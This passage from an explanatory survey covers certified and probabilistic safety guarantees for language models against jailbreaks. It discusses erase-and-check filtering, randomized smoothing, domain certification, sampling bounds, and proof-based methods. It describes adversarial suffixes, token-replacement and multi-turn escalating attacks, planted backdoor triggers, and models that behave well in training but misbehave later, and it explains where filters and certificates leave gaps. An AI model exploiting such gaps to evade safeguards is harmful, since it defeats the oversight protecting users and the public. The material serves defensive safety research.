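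False alarms limit how many versions of a prompt the wrapper can check. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.3 percent of the versions of safe prompts, independently of each other. With 21 checks per prompt, the wrapper would reject about 6 percent of safe prompts. To keep that rate with 20,876 checks, the filter could make only about one false alarm per 340,000 checks. Errors on versions of the same prompt are not independent, so the true requirement is less strict. But shortened prompts are often ambiguous, as when "How do I kill a process in Linux?" is cut to "How do I kill a", and this makes false alarms harder to avoid.

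Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small classifier, DistilBERT, to recognize shortened safe prompts as safe. The classifier flagged all 120 harmful test prompts, and the wrapper accepted 98 percent of safe ones. Without the deletions, an attack with a 20-token suffix got every harmful prompt past the classifier. Checking a random fifth of the shortened versions caught more than 90 percent of the attacked prompts, although the proof requires checking every shortened version.

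### Randomized smoothing

Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if the detector flags even one version of it. A wrapper that rejected a prompt only when the detector flagged a majority of the shortened versions would be much weaker, and Kumar and colleagues prove that it could never certify a suffix longer than half the number of deletions. Randomized smoothing also runs a detector on many altered copies of the prompt, but it alters them at random and measures the share that the detector flags. RS-Del, for example, deletes random tokens.

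Chen and colleagues compute how far an attacker can lower the share of altered copies that the detector flags. Suppose this share is p_A for a harmful prompt before the attack. The proof uses no information about the detector's internals, so it has to cover the case where the flagged copies are the ones that help the attacker most. Each possible copy has one probability of arising from the original prompt and another of arising from the attacked prompt. In the worst case, the flagged copies are the set whose probabilities under the original prompt add up to p_A and whose probabilities under the attacked prompt have the smallest total.

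This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of fixed capacity with items of different weights and values. Because items can be divided here, taking those with the lowest ratio of value to weight first gives the exact answer. No method that uses only p_A can prove a higher bound, because some detector with that score performs this badly.

If the wrapper replaces each token with a blank with probability β, this rule gives the same bound as for RS-Del. When an attacker replaces r tokens, the copies that still show any of the original r tokens have a ratio of 0, so they go into the knapsack first. Their weights add up to 1 − β^r, and all other copies have a ratio of 1. If p_A exceeds 1 − β^r, the flagged share after the attack is therefore at least

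p_A − (1 − β^r).

With β = 0.1 and p_A = 0.999, the bound is 0.099 after one replacement, 0.009 after two and zero after three.

These numbers are far below one half, so the wrapper can't require the detector to flag a majority of copies before rejecting a prompt. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, so the wrapper rejects a prompt if the detector flags more than about one altered copy in 22,000. With this threshold, and with random tokens instead of blanks, a detector based on GPT-4o kept flagging AdvBench prompts after an average of 2.02 arbitrary token replacements. Raising the threshold shrinks the radius considerably. With blanks, the average radius over three detectors was 1.64 at a threshold of 0.000046, 0.89 at 0.01, and zero at 0.1.

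The wrapper needs a lot of computation because its threshold is so low. It would need about 65,000 copies of each incoming prompt to have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one flag at a rate of 0.000046. The certificates were computed with a million copies per prompt, and each holds only with 99 percent confidence because p_A is an estimate. All the experiments together took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts, but they did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set.

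A radius much larger than two would make little sense for short requests, because replacing two or three words in many of them removes the harmful meaning, and the detector should then stop flagging the text. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many words could be replaced in each request before this became possible, and the average was 2.12. In one configuration, where GPT-4o filled in the blanks before detection, the average certified radius was 2.76. Some of these certificates must therefore cover texts that, by the team's estimates, may no longer ask for anything harmful.

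Their guarantee for suffixes, as described in the revised paper, is narrower than the one in the October 2025 abstract, which covers any possible attack with an average suffix length of 6.41. In the revised paper, the wrapper leaves the first ten tokens of the prompt unchanged, adds padding at the end and randomly alters tokens after the tenth. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, 6.41 is the number of tokens an attacker may replace after the tenth. The guarantee does not cover insertions or deletions. If the wrapper alters every token after the tenth, the certified radius becomes infinite, but only because the detector then ignores everything after the first ten tokens.

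Smoothing also makes attacks harder to find, which can create false confidence. Three randomized defenses still refused 62 to 88 percent of the time against the optimized suffixes that broke the four deterministic ones. Chen and colleagues consider these figures much too optimistic, because a 20-token suffix is long enough to make a harmful request look safe. The randomness probably kept the search from finding such suffixes.

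### Synonyms and conversations

Smoothing certificates usually lose strength because random changes damage the text. *CluCERT*, which Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) first released in December 2025, aims to keep the changed text meaningful. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The method then replaces random words with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning, keeps only the largest group and takes a vote among its texts. Wang and colleagues report larger certified radii with less computation than earlier smoothing methods.

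Their certificates need additional assumptions. In their theorem, changing d words of an n-word input moves an answer's share by at most

γ × (1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)),

where s is the number of words left unaltered and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. The expression in parentheses is the probability that at least one changed word stays in the text. With n = 20, s = 5 and d = 2, it is 0.447. For a choice between two answers, the leading one then needs 94.7 percent of the vote if γ = 1, but only 72.4 percent if γ = 0.5. The algorithm takes γ as an input, so the certificate is valid only if someone has shown that the chosen value holds for every permitted change.

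The discarding step has a similar problem. The theorem bounds how much an attack can change the vote among all copies, but the algorithm counts only the copies it keeps. Suppose 60 percent of the copies give the right answer and the method discards all the others. The right answer's share of the remaining copies is then 100 percent, and the formula with γ = 1 certifies two word changes. But two changes can affect 44.7 percent of the original copies, so the right answer could fall to about 15 percent of all copies. The certified radius also applies to the shortened input, so it does not directly count changes to the full text.

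In a conversation, an attacker can try again at every turn and adapt to the replies. Liu, Chong and colleagues tried to extend certificates to several turns in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (August 2026). Let p be the lowest probability that the next turn ends safely, over every safe state of the conversation and every permitted message. After k turns, the conversation is still safe with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this bound is about 60 percent after 10 turns and 36 percent after 20.

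To improve on this, Liu, Chong and colleagues define a second number, β (unrelated to the blanking probability above). From every safe state, there is a probability of at least β that the next turn both ends safely and keeps a set fraction of the conversation's distance from the unsafe states. They prove that the conversation stays safe for k turns with probability at least β^k, which is a higher bound than p^k when β is greater than p.

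However, β can't be greater than p, because any turn that ends safely and keeps its distance also ends safely. The new bound is therefore never better than the simple one. For Llama-2-7B, the paper gives β as 0.79 and p as 0.78, but both are estimates from samples, and the difference can only come from how the team estimated them.

Another part of the method divides conversations into groups and bounds the risk within and between groups separately. This could improve the bound if the riskiest states were confined to a few turns, but an attacker may be able to force more moves between groups. The team also drew the groups from 500 safe conversations, which may not include the states an attacker would reach. They estimated each group's safety from 100 samples, which does not establish a worst case over every state in the group.

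Even if the assumptions held, the guarantee would be narrow. It covers only conversations in which each message is within five character edits of a reference message, while real multi-turn attackers write new messages that escalate gradually. For GPT-4o, the reported lower bound on the probability that the model stays safe is 55 percent after five turns and 32 percent after ten. In tests with escalating attacks, the model stayed safe in 78 percent of five-turn conversations. This doesn't confirm the bound, since a stronger attack might succeed more often.

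### Domain certification

All of these methods start from a known prompt and limit how far an attacker may change it. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks the answer instead, so it can cover every prompt. The method is for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for health questions that should not help with tax fraud.

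The method, VALID, uses two models. A capable model L receives the prompt x and proposes an answer y. A small guide model G, trained only on permitted text, then computes the probability G(y) of that answer without seeing the prompt. If y has N tokens, the wrapper accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k is a chosen number that sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, L proposes another, up to T times in all, and then the wrapper declines to answer.

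The bound follows almost directly from this rule. Fix any answer y and any prompt x. If y fails the test, the wrapper never returns it. If y passes, each attempt produces it with probability L(y | x), which the test has just shown to be at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Over T attempts, the probability of returning y is therefore at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt does not appear in this expression, so the bound holds for all prompts of any length, including jailbreaks nobody has invented yet.

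In an example from Emde and colleagues, L gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is permitted and 0.01 if it is forbidden. L's probability is then 2 times the guide's per token for the permitted answer and 10 times for the forbidden one. Setting k = 2 allows a factor of 4 per token, so the wrapper accepts the permitted answer and rejects the forbidden one. For a forbidden answer of ten tokens and one attempt, the bound is

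(4 × 0.01)^10 = 0.04^10, or about 10^−14.

A jailbreak that makes L more likely to give the forbidden answer doesn't help the attacker, because it raises the ratio and the answer is still rejected. To get the answer accepted, the attacker has to find a prompt that lowers its probability to at most 0.04 per token on average. L then produces the answer with probability at most about 10^−14.

### From one answer to a class of answers

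This bound covers one exact string, but a forbidden idea can be worded in a huge number of ways. There are about 10^47 strings of ten GPT-2 tokens, and if 10^14 of them each had a bound of 10^−14, their total probability could still be 1.

Adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers of length N gives

T × 2^(kN) × (the guide's total probability of producing any of them).

With k = 2 and ten tokens, the multiplier is about a million, so a guide that produced forbidden text with a total probability of 10^−9 would give a useful bound of 0.001. For 100 tokens, the multiplier is about 10^60, so the guide's total probability would have to be smaller than 10^−60, which no amount of sampling could establish.

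Emde and colleagues consider the sum intractable, partly because nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely. They instead take a finite collection of off-topic answers and report the largest bound for any single one. A certificate of 10^−5 means that no answer in the collection has a probability above 10^−5 on any prompt. The system could still give off-topic answers more often than once in 100,000 requests.

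The difference is large in practice. At ten requests a second, a system receives about 315 million requests a year. A bound of 10^−9 on the probability of one particular answer on each request would allow that answer about once every three years on average. If a million wordings each had this bound, the system could still produce one of them about 315,000 times a year.

### What the restriction costs

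For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the capable model and trained a 184-million-parameter guide on PubMedQA, a collection of questions about medical research. When they set k so that the wrapper rejected 10 percent of permitted answers, at least 95 percent of the off-topic answers had bounds below 10^−10. The wrapper had to reject 15 percent of permitted answers to bring the bound for every off-topic answer in the collection below 10^−5. Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the rejections at many settings and raised the bound only fivefold.

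They also tested how useful the model remained with the wrapper. A question counted as correct only if Llama chose the right option and the wrapper would have accepted a written version of the correct answer. On PubMedQA, Llama scored 73.4 percent without the wrapper, 66.7 percent with a certificate of 10^−5 and 47.7 percent with one of 10^−10. On medical questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models, it scored only 37.1 percent with a certificate of 1, which rules out nothing, and 14.1 percent with one of 10^−10. The guide was trained on research questions, so it probably gave many correct exam answers too low a probability for the wrapper to accept them.

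An on-topic answer can still be harmful. The guide tests whether an answer resembles permitted text, and a dangerous dose can be written in the same style as a safe one. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The guide also doesn't take the prompt as input, so if the permitted topic is tax advice, it may accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often to shower.

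The method works much less well for a general assistant. Its guide would have to learn from text on nearly every subject, including chemistry and computer security, so it would give many harmful answers a fairly high probability. If the guide gives each token of a harmful N-token answer a probability of 0.3, the bound with k = 2 is 1.2^N, which is vacuous because it always exceeds 1.

### Comparing the guarantees

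The table uses the settings described above.

| | Erase-and-check | Randomized smoothing | Domain certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts covered | A flagged prompt plus a limited number of added tokens | A tested prompt with about two tokens replaced | Every prompt |
| Guaranteed quantity | The wrapper rejects the prompt | The share of flagged copies stays above 0.000046 | The probability of one given answer |
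| Cost | 21 filter runs for a 20-token suffix, 20,876 for three scattered tokens among 50 | A million detector runs per certificate, and about 65,000 per prompt in use | Training a small guide and running it on each proposed answer |
| Needed for practical value | The filter recognizes plain harmful requests | Other harmful requests score like the tested ones | The guide finds forbidden answers very unlikely |

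Erase-and-check gives the strongest result for the computation it needs, because a few checks protect against an enormous number of suffixes. However, it depends on the filter recognizing harmful requests, and even an exact proof about a guardrail's final layer would not show that the filter recognizes all of them. Domain certification avoids this problem because it does not classify the prompt, but it bounds a much less useful quantity.

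A developer can combine the methods by screening the prompt with erase-and-check and then testing the answer with domain certification. Both guarantees still hold, because each step can only turn an answer into a refusal. The combination may refuse more legitimate requests than either method alone, but its rate of such refusals is at most the sum of the two separate rates. An attack could still succeed if the filter misses the request and the harmful answer reads like permitted text.

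## What can be established when the worst case is out of reach?

No verifier can yet bound the worst case of a whole language model, so researchers also work on weaker statements. Some are proven, but they cover only an average over many prompts or the answers to a single prompt. Others are estimates with no guarantee for the particular model.

### Failure rates over random prompts

Testers can limit the share of a prompt set that fails by drawing prompts at random and counting failures. A method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934 turns the count into an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is the rate at which the testers would have had only a 5 percent chance of seeing so few failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives

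p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n when n is large. With no failures in 10,000 prompts, the limit is 0.03 percent.

The 95 percent confidence means that if many teams repeated the experiment, at least 95 percent of them would get an upper limit no lower than the true rate. Researchers often also report a lower limit and divide the 5 percent between the two ends, which raises the upper limit in this example to 0.037 percent. The method works for a model of any size and doesn't need the weights. It requires only that the testers draw prompts independently from one distribution.

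The limit offers little protection against an attacker. A 20-token suffix that can use any tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 10^94 prompts, so a limit of 0.03 percent still allows about 3 × 10^90 jailbreaks, and an attacker who optimizes suffixes is searching for those prompts. More testing doesn't solve the problem, because testers would need about 3 × 10^94 clean results, three times the number of prompts in the set, to bring the limit down to a single bad prompt.

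Testers can make the result more relevant by sampling prompts that resemble attacks. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for social bias. Its method, LLMCert-B, takes prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, puts the same random prefix in front of each, and has a bias detector compare the answers. In one version, the prefix is a well-known jailbreak mixed with instructions from other jailbreaks, with some tokens changed at random. Each certificate uses 50 prefixes and takes a minute or two.

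On prompts about professions, GPT-4's answers were unbiased 99.8 percent of the time without a prefix and 99.9 percent with the original jailbreak. With the mixed jailbreaks, the certified range for this rate was 80 to 96 percent on average, so a test with the original jailbreak alone would have missed the weakness. Mistral-7B's answers were unbiased 100 percent of the time without a prefix, but the certified range with mixed jailbreaks was 22 to 42 percent.

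Chaudhary and colleagues state that their certificates describe average-case behavior, because they have no proof that any of the prefixes is the worst. The certificates also bound the detector's verdicts, which matched human judgments in 76 percent of cases. Each certificate has 95 percent confidence, so about 12 of the 250 on professions could be wrong by chance.

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, October 2025) applied the same kind of interval to conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals, the researchers had language models write milder questions on related subjects, kept 100 of them, and linked those with similar meanings. A simulated attacker then asked a series of these questions. In the adaptive version, the attacker tended to move closer to the harmful goal after an answer and further away after a refusal. In the random version, it ignored the links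 when picking questions and sometimes put a jailbreak in front of them. GPT-4o judged whether any reply revealed the dangerous information.

The table gives 95 percent intervals for the share of conversations that ended in a catastrophic reply. Each interval comes from 50 conversations, and the table shows medians over the harmful goals.

| Model | Chemistry and biology, adaptive | Cybercrime, random | Cybercrime, adaptive |
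|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6–40.3% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The lower limits are more useful than the upper ones. A lower limit of 72 percent shows that this simple attack usually works on DeepSeek-R1. The upper limits can't show that a model is safe, because even the lowest in the table, from 50 clean conversations, is 7.1 percent. The results also depend heavily on the assumed attacker. On cybercrime, Claude Sonnet 4 looks much safer against random questions than against adaptive ones, and a real attacker could succeed more often than either method.

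### Every possible answer to one prompt

Even with a fixed prompt, a model that samples its tokens can give many different answers. BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, bounds the probability that the answer breaks a rule. Its bounds hold with certainty, apart from rounding. The rule must be one that no continuation can repair once a partial answer has broken it, such as "never use the delete command". The method is a branch and bound search over answers:

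1. Start with the empty answer, which has probability 1, and mark it as unfinished.
2. Take the most probable unfinished answer and run the model on it once. This gives the probability of every possible next token.
3. Extend the answer by each token in turn. If an extended answer breaks the rule, discard it and add its probability to a running total V. If it is complete, mark it as finished. Keep the others as unfinished.
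4. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

If answers that have already broken the rule have a total probability of V, and unfinished answers have a total probability of U, the probability of breaking the rule lies between V and V + U. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a model writes short computer commands. After the first run, forbidden tokens account for 10 percent of the probability and ending the answer accounts for 1 percent, so the bounds are 10 and 99 percent. After ten runs, the bounds are 20 and 30 percent.

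BEAVER needs only the model's output probabilities, so loose bounds inside the network don't affect it. Wadhwa and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using at most 100 runs per prompt. The models had to solve math problems, avoid revealing real email addresses, and, after a jailbreak, complete code without known security flaws. The baseline sampled whole answers and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. In the table, "risky" means the method proved a violation probability above 10 percent.

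| Model | Average gap between bounds, math: sampling / BEAVER | Prompts proved risky, email: sampling / BEAVER | Prompts proved risky, code: sampling / BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2 / 1.3 points | 15% / 67% | 4% / 33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.8 / 4.4 points | 20% / 68% | 0.5% / 26% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.7 / 2.2 points | 16% / 66% | 1% / 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2 / 1.9 points | 18% / 69% | 0% / 25% |

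The upper and lower bounds in the math results are close together. For example, Qwen3-4B's probability of answering correctly, averaged over 100 problems, is provably between 34.3 and 35.6 percent. The other two columns count only the prompts that BEAVER proved risky, so a prompt it doesn't label risky may still be risky.

The answers in these tests had at most 32 tokens, and longer ones would be much harder. If a model gives its most probable token a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most probable 32-token answer has a probability of about 3 percent, and the most probable 500-token answer about 10^−23. Any practical search would leave nearly all the long answers unfinished, so it could not prove that violations are rare. Checking the rule must also take little compute, because each run produces about 150,000 extended answers. The search also needs the model's full output probabilities,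 which many companies don't reveal.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for harmful answers that are too rare for sampling to find. They compute a direction inside the model that separates 64 harmful answers from 64 harmless ones, and the search favors partial answers that are probable and point in the harmful direction. The total probability of the harmful answers found is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the direction is a poor guide.

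In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found no harmful answer and gave a 95 percent interval of 0 to 5.2 percent for the probability of one. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10^−7, but the upper limit from sampling is more than 100,000 times larger. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar request, the proven lower bound was about 2 × 10^−14, which is too small to matter in practice. Such bounds can refute a claim that a model never gives a harmful answer. Showing that it rarely does requires an upper bound, for which Nazeri and colleagues still rely on sampling.

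### Estimates of very rare failures

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a very rare failure with far fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to a single prompt by altering the model's activations to create an unsafe version, then sampling answers from that version. The method weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

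Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 10^−6 in the original model and 10^−2 in the unsafe version. In 10,000 samples from the unsafe version, it appears about 100 times, and each appearance counts as 10^−4, the ratio of the two probabilities. Dividing the total by 10,000 gives the correct 10^−6. However, the estimate can be far too low if the unsafe version seldom gives the harmful answers that the original model gives.

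In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC studied a similar problem, asking how likely a random prompt was to make a chosen token the top prediction of a transformer with one, two or four layers. To learn the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts from each of eight distributions. They also tested methods that used far less computation. Some searched for prompts that produce the token and reweighted them. Another, called QLD, split the final activation of each sampled prompt into a part that favors the token and a remainder. It combined every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 prompts gave 100 million artificial activations. The method assumes the two parts are independent.

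Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the ranking of such methods depends on the scoring rule. The search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, which made the score that Wu and Hilton used infinite. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which are unavailable in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

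They also proposed an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the points that reach each level also reach the next, six levels give an estimate of 10^−6. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, this method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. With heavy penalties for underestimates, QLD won because it tends to overestimate.

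A tendency to overestimate is useful in a safety test but much weaker than an upper bound, because it may not hold for another model or type of prompt. The estimator that works in stages also produced some severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu traced these to the bell-like distribution they had assumed for the activations, whose tails did not match those of the real distribution.

### Estimating without running the model

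The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to replace sampling with estimates computed from a network's weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that random sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well.

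ARC has reached this goal for one simple kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feed-forward networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. Like bound propagation, it works through the network layer by layer, but it carries forward an approximate distribution instead of guaranteed ranges. It describes this distribution by its averages, covariances and further measures of dependence called cumulants.

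For networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version of the algorithm reaches a typical error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε to shrink at least as fast as 1/n. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did particularly well on rare events, where sampling struggles. Sampling with k samples is nearly useless for probabilities well below 1/k, but with similar computation the algorithm sometimes came within 30 percent of probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/k.

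The theorem bounds the average error over random choices of weights, so it does not guarantee that the estimate for any particular network is close. An estimate without that guarantee can allow for unexplained errors cancelling out. Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1. A proof that bounds every term separately can show only that the sum is at most 10,000. An estimate that treats the terms as unrelated puts the sum's typical size at about 100.

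Training models against such estimates, as ARC plans to do, could also help with rare dangerous events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ordinary training may never encounter such an event, in which case the model doesn't learn to avoid it. An estimate computed from the weights could still include the event. ARC hopes to use such estimates to detect models that behave well on every training input but would misbehave later.

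Trained networks are still far out of reach. Training creates dependencies between neurons that the current algorithm doesn't track, and ARC expects that a better algorithm would need some form of "advice" about which dependencies matter. ARC compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the advice after every training step, which ARC expects to be much harder. The current results also don't cover attention. Even for random networks, matching sampling remains an open problem when depth grows in proportion to width. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the organization's research agenda an ambitious bet.

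Even an accurate estimate for a trained model would describe an average over a distribution of inputs. A planted trigger of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe could appear in random prompts with probability 10^−50, and the person who planted it could still use it every time.

### Proofs from understanding a model

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of how a model works to shorten proofs about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, to find the largest number in a short list. They then proved lower bounds on accuracy, the share of all possible lists that a model gets right. These bounds are certain, but they only cover average performance. A proof of 95 percent accuracy allows errors on up to 5 percent of lists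 and doesn't identify those lists.

The longest proof runs the model on every list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes about 16.8 million runs and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof is possible because inspecting the models shows that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Once the largest number and the number at the reading position are fixed, each remaining position contributes separately to the result, much as in Ataei's exact method for single heads. The worst choice is therefore the same number at every remaining position, apart from small effects of the order of the numbers, which the proof can bound. The proof then only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers, or about 262,000 combinations times a small factor for how often each number appears.

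Even shorter proofs replace the head's matrices with simple approximations, such as a single direction that represents a number's size, and bound the error. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally certified lower accuracy, but more faithful explanations of the model led to tighter bounds. Researchers can therefore use the length and tightness of a proof to test an explanation.

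The main obstacle was the small differences between each matrix and its approximation. These differences had no pattern that a proof could use, so the proof had to assume they combined in the worst way. Suppose a score is the product of four matrices, and each approximation may be off by 5 percent. The proof must then allow for an error of about 22 percent in the product, even if the real errors mostly cancel. As in bound propagation, these errors compound with depth.

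### Automata and programs

Another way to shorten a proof is to translate the transformer into something easier to check, such as a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one state to another as it reads each token. Suppose an automaton has 1,000 states and the measured quantity depends only on its final state. A computer can then find the worst case over a free 20-token suffix by working out which states are reachable after each token. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes at most about a billion steps, although the set contains 10^94 prompts.

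Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used weighted automata for such translations. These machines attach numbers to their moves, so they can assign a value to each text, which suits a model that outputs probabilities. They can be harder to check, because the value may depend on the whole path and not only on the final state.

A bound on the automaton gives a bound on the transformer only if the difference between them is also bounded. If the automaton's worst case is 0.2 and the two never differ by more than 0.1 on the prompt set, the transformer's worst case is at most 0.3. But proving that the difference never exceeds 0.1 is another worst-case problem over the same prompts. If researchers only compare the two on random prompts, they get a Clopper-Pearson limit on how often the two disagree, and the automaton may still be wrong on the prompts an attacker would choose.

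Ladner and Althoff's certificates for GPT-2 show how hard it is to prove such a match even for a single layer. A developer could avoid the translation by training a model that has the form of a readable program, or by deploying the extracted program itself. The program would then need to perform as well as the original model.

### Could AI systems write the proofs?

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, often in a form that a computer can check. They could do much of the work of writing proofs about models. Gross and colleagues had to design many proof strategies by hand for transformers with a single attention layer, while GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. An AI system could look for a separate explanation of each head, choose which cases to split, and revise the proof whenever a bound was too loose.

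Developers wouldn't have to trust the AI system that writes the proof. A small, well-tested program can check every step, so even a mistaken or dishonest system can't get an invalid proof accepted. People would still have to check that the theorem is the one they want proved.

Attackers have found jailbreaks for many models, so a claim that no prompt produces a certain kind of harmful answer is often false. When it is false, better provers can't help, and the most an AI system could do is find a counterexample.

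A true statement may also have no proof of practical length. Mathematicians usually try to prove statements they expect to be true for some reason, but a logit might stay below a threshold on all 10^94 suffixes only because a huge number of unrelated sums happen to come out low. The hardness theorems are another reason to doubt that a short proof exists. An AI system that is better at finding proofs doesn't change how long the shortest one is.

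A proof can count as short here even if it is far too long for a person to read or write, because a computer can check it. A computer could check a proof with 10^15 steps, or 1,000 for each weight of a model with a trillion parameters.

The hardness theorems alone do not determine whether ordinary trained models have short proofs of useful properties. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied would be an easy place to start testing this, because their exact accuracy is known. An AI system could look for proofs that are as short as the existing ones but certify higher accuracy. Researchers could then repeat the test on models with two or more layers and measure how quickly the best proofs grow. Finding a short proof would settle the question for that model, whether a person or an AI system found it. A failed search would be weak evidence that no short proof exists.

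## What would a partial guarantee add to a safety case?

A developer who wants to deploy a model can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough, such as a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope specifies the system and the uses it covers. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the case convinces them otherwise.

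A certificate would be one piece of evidence among many in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues list formal proofs alongside tests, mathematical models, expert judgments and records of company procedures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also expects a mix of evidence. It would count a red team's failure to break a safeguard, but only with a separate argument that the team was capable and had good reason to try hard. AISI considers it unclear whether formal proofs can scale to the most advanced models.

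In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare these proposals with practice in older industries and find the proposals too narrow. In most AI proposals, they write, the argument is that a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on careful engineering decisions throughout its design as well as on successful test flights. They also criticize a published framework that supports the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Someone could easily make the same mistake with a certificate, because a proof that g(p) ≤ t on a prompt set S supports a safety claim only alongside an argument that S contains the prompts that matter and that g measures the harm.

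No safety case or risk report from 2026 appears to rest on a formal bound over prompts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with experience from earlier models, results from deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of the training process, and an assessment of the models' behavior.

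Outside reviewers don't always accept such arguments. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents. The layers of defense in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, are alignment, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

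### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to claim that its chat assistant will not give users working instructions for making a biological weapon. A filter checks every prompt, and the company has also trained the model to refuse. This resembles a real design. In a 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic describes classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. The company's claim could rest on five steps:

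1. The filter flags plainly worded requests for such instructions.
2. Replacing words with synonyms doesn't get a request past the filter.
3. Adding text to a request doesn't get it past the filter.
4. Every prompt goes through the filter, and the assistant never answers a flagged prompt.
5. No other kind of prompt produces the instructions.

A sampling bound can support step 1. Suppose experts write a large pool of requests, the company draws 500 at random, and the filter flags them all. The company can then say with 95 percent confidence that the filter misses at most 0.6 percent of the pool. But if the filter does miss 0.6 percent, someone who tries 500 random requests from the pool has a 95 percent chance of finding one that it misses. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of requests that the experts didn't think of.

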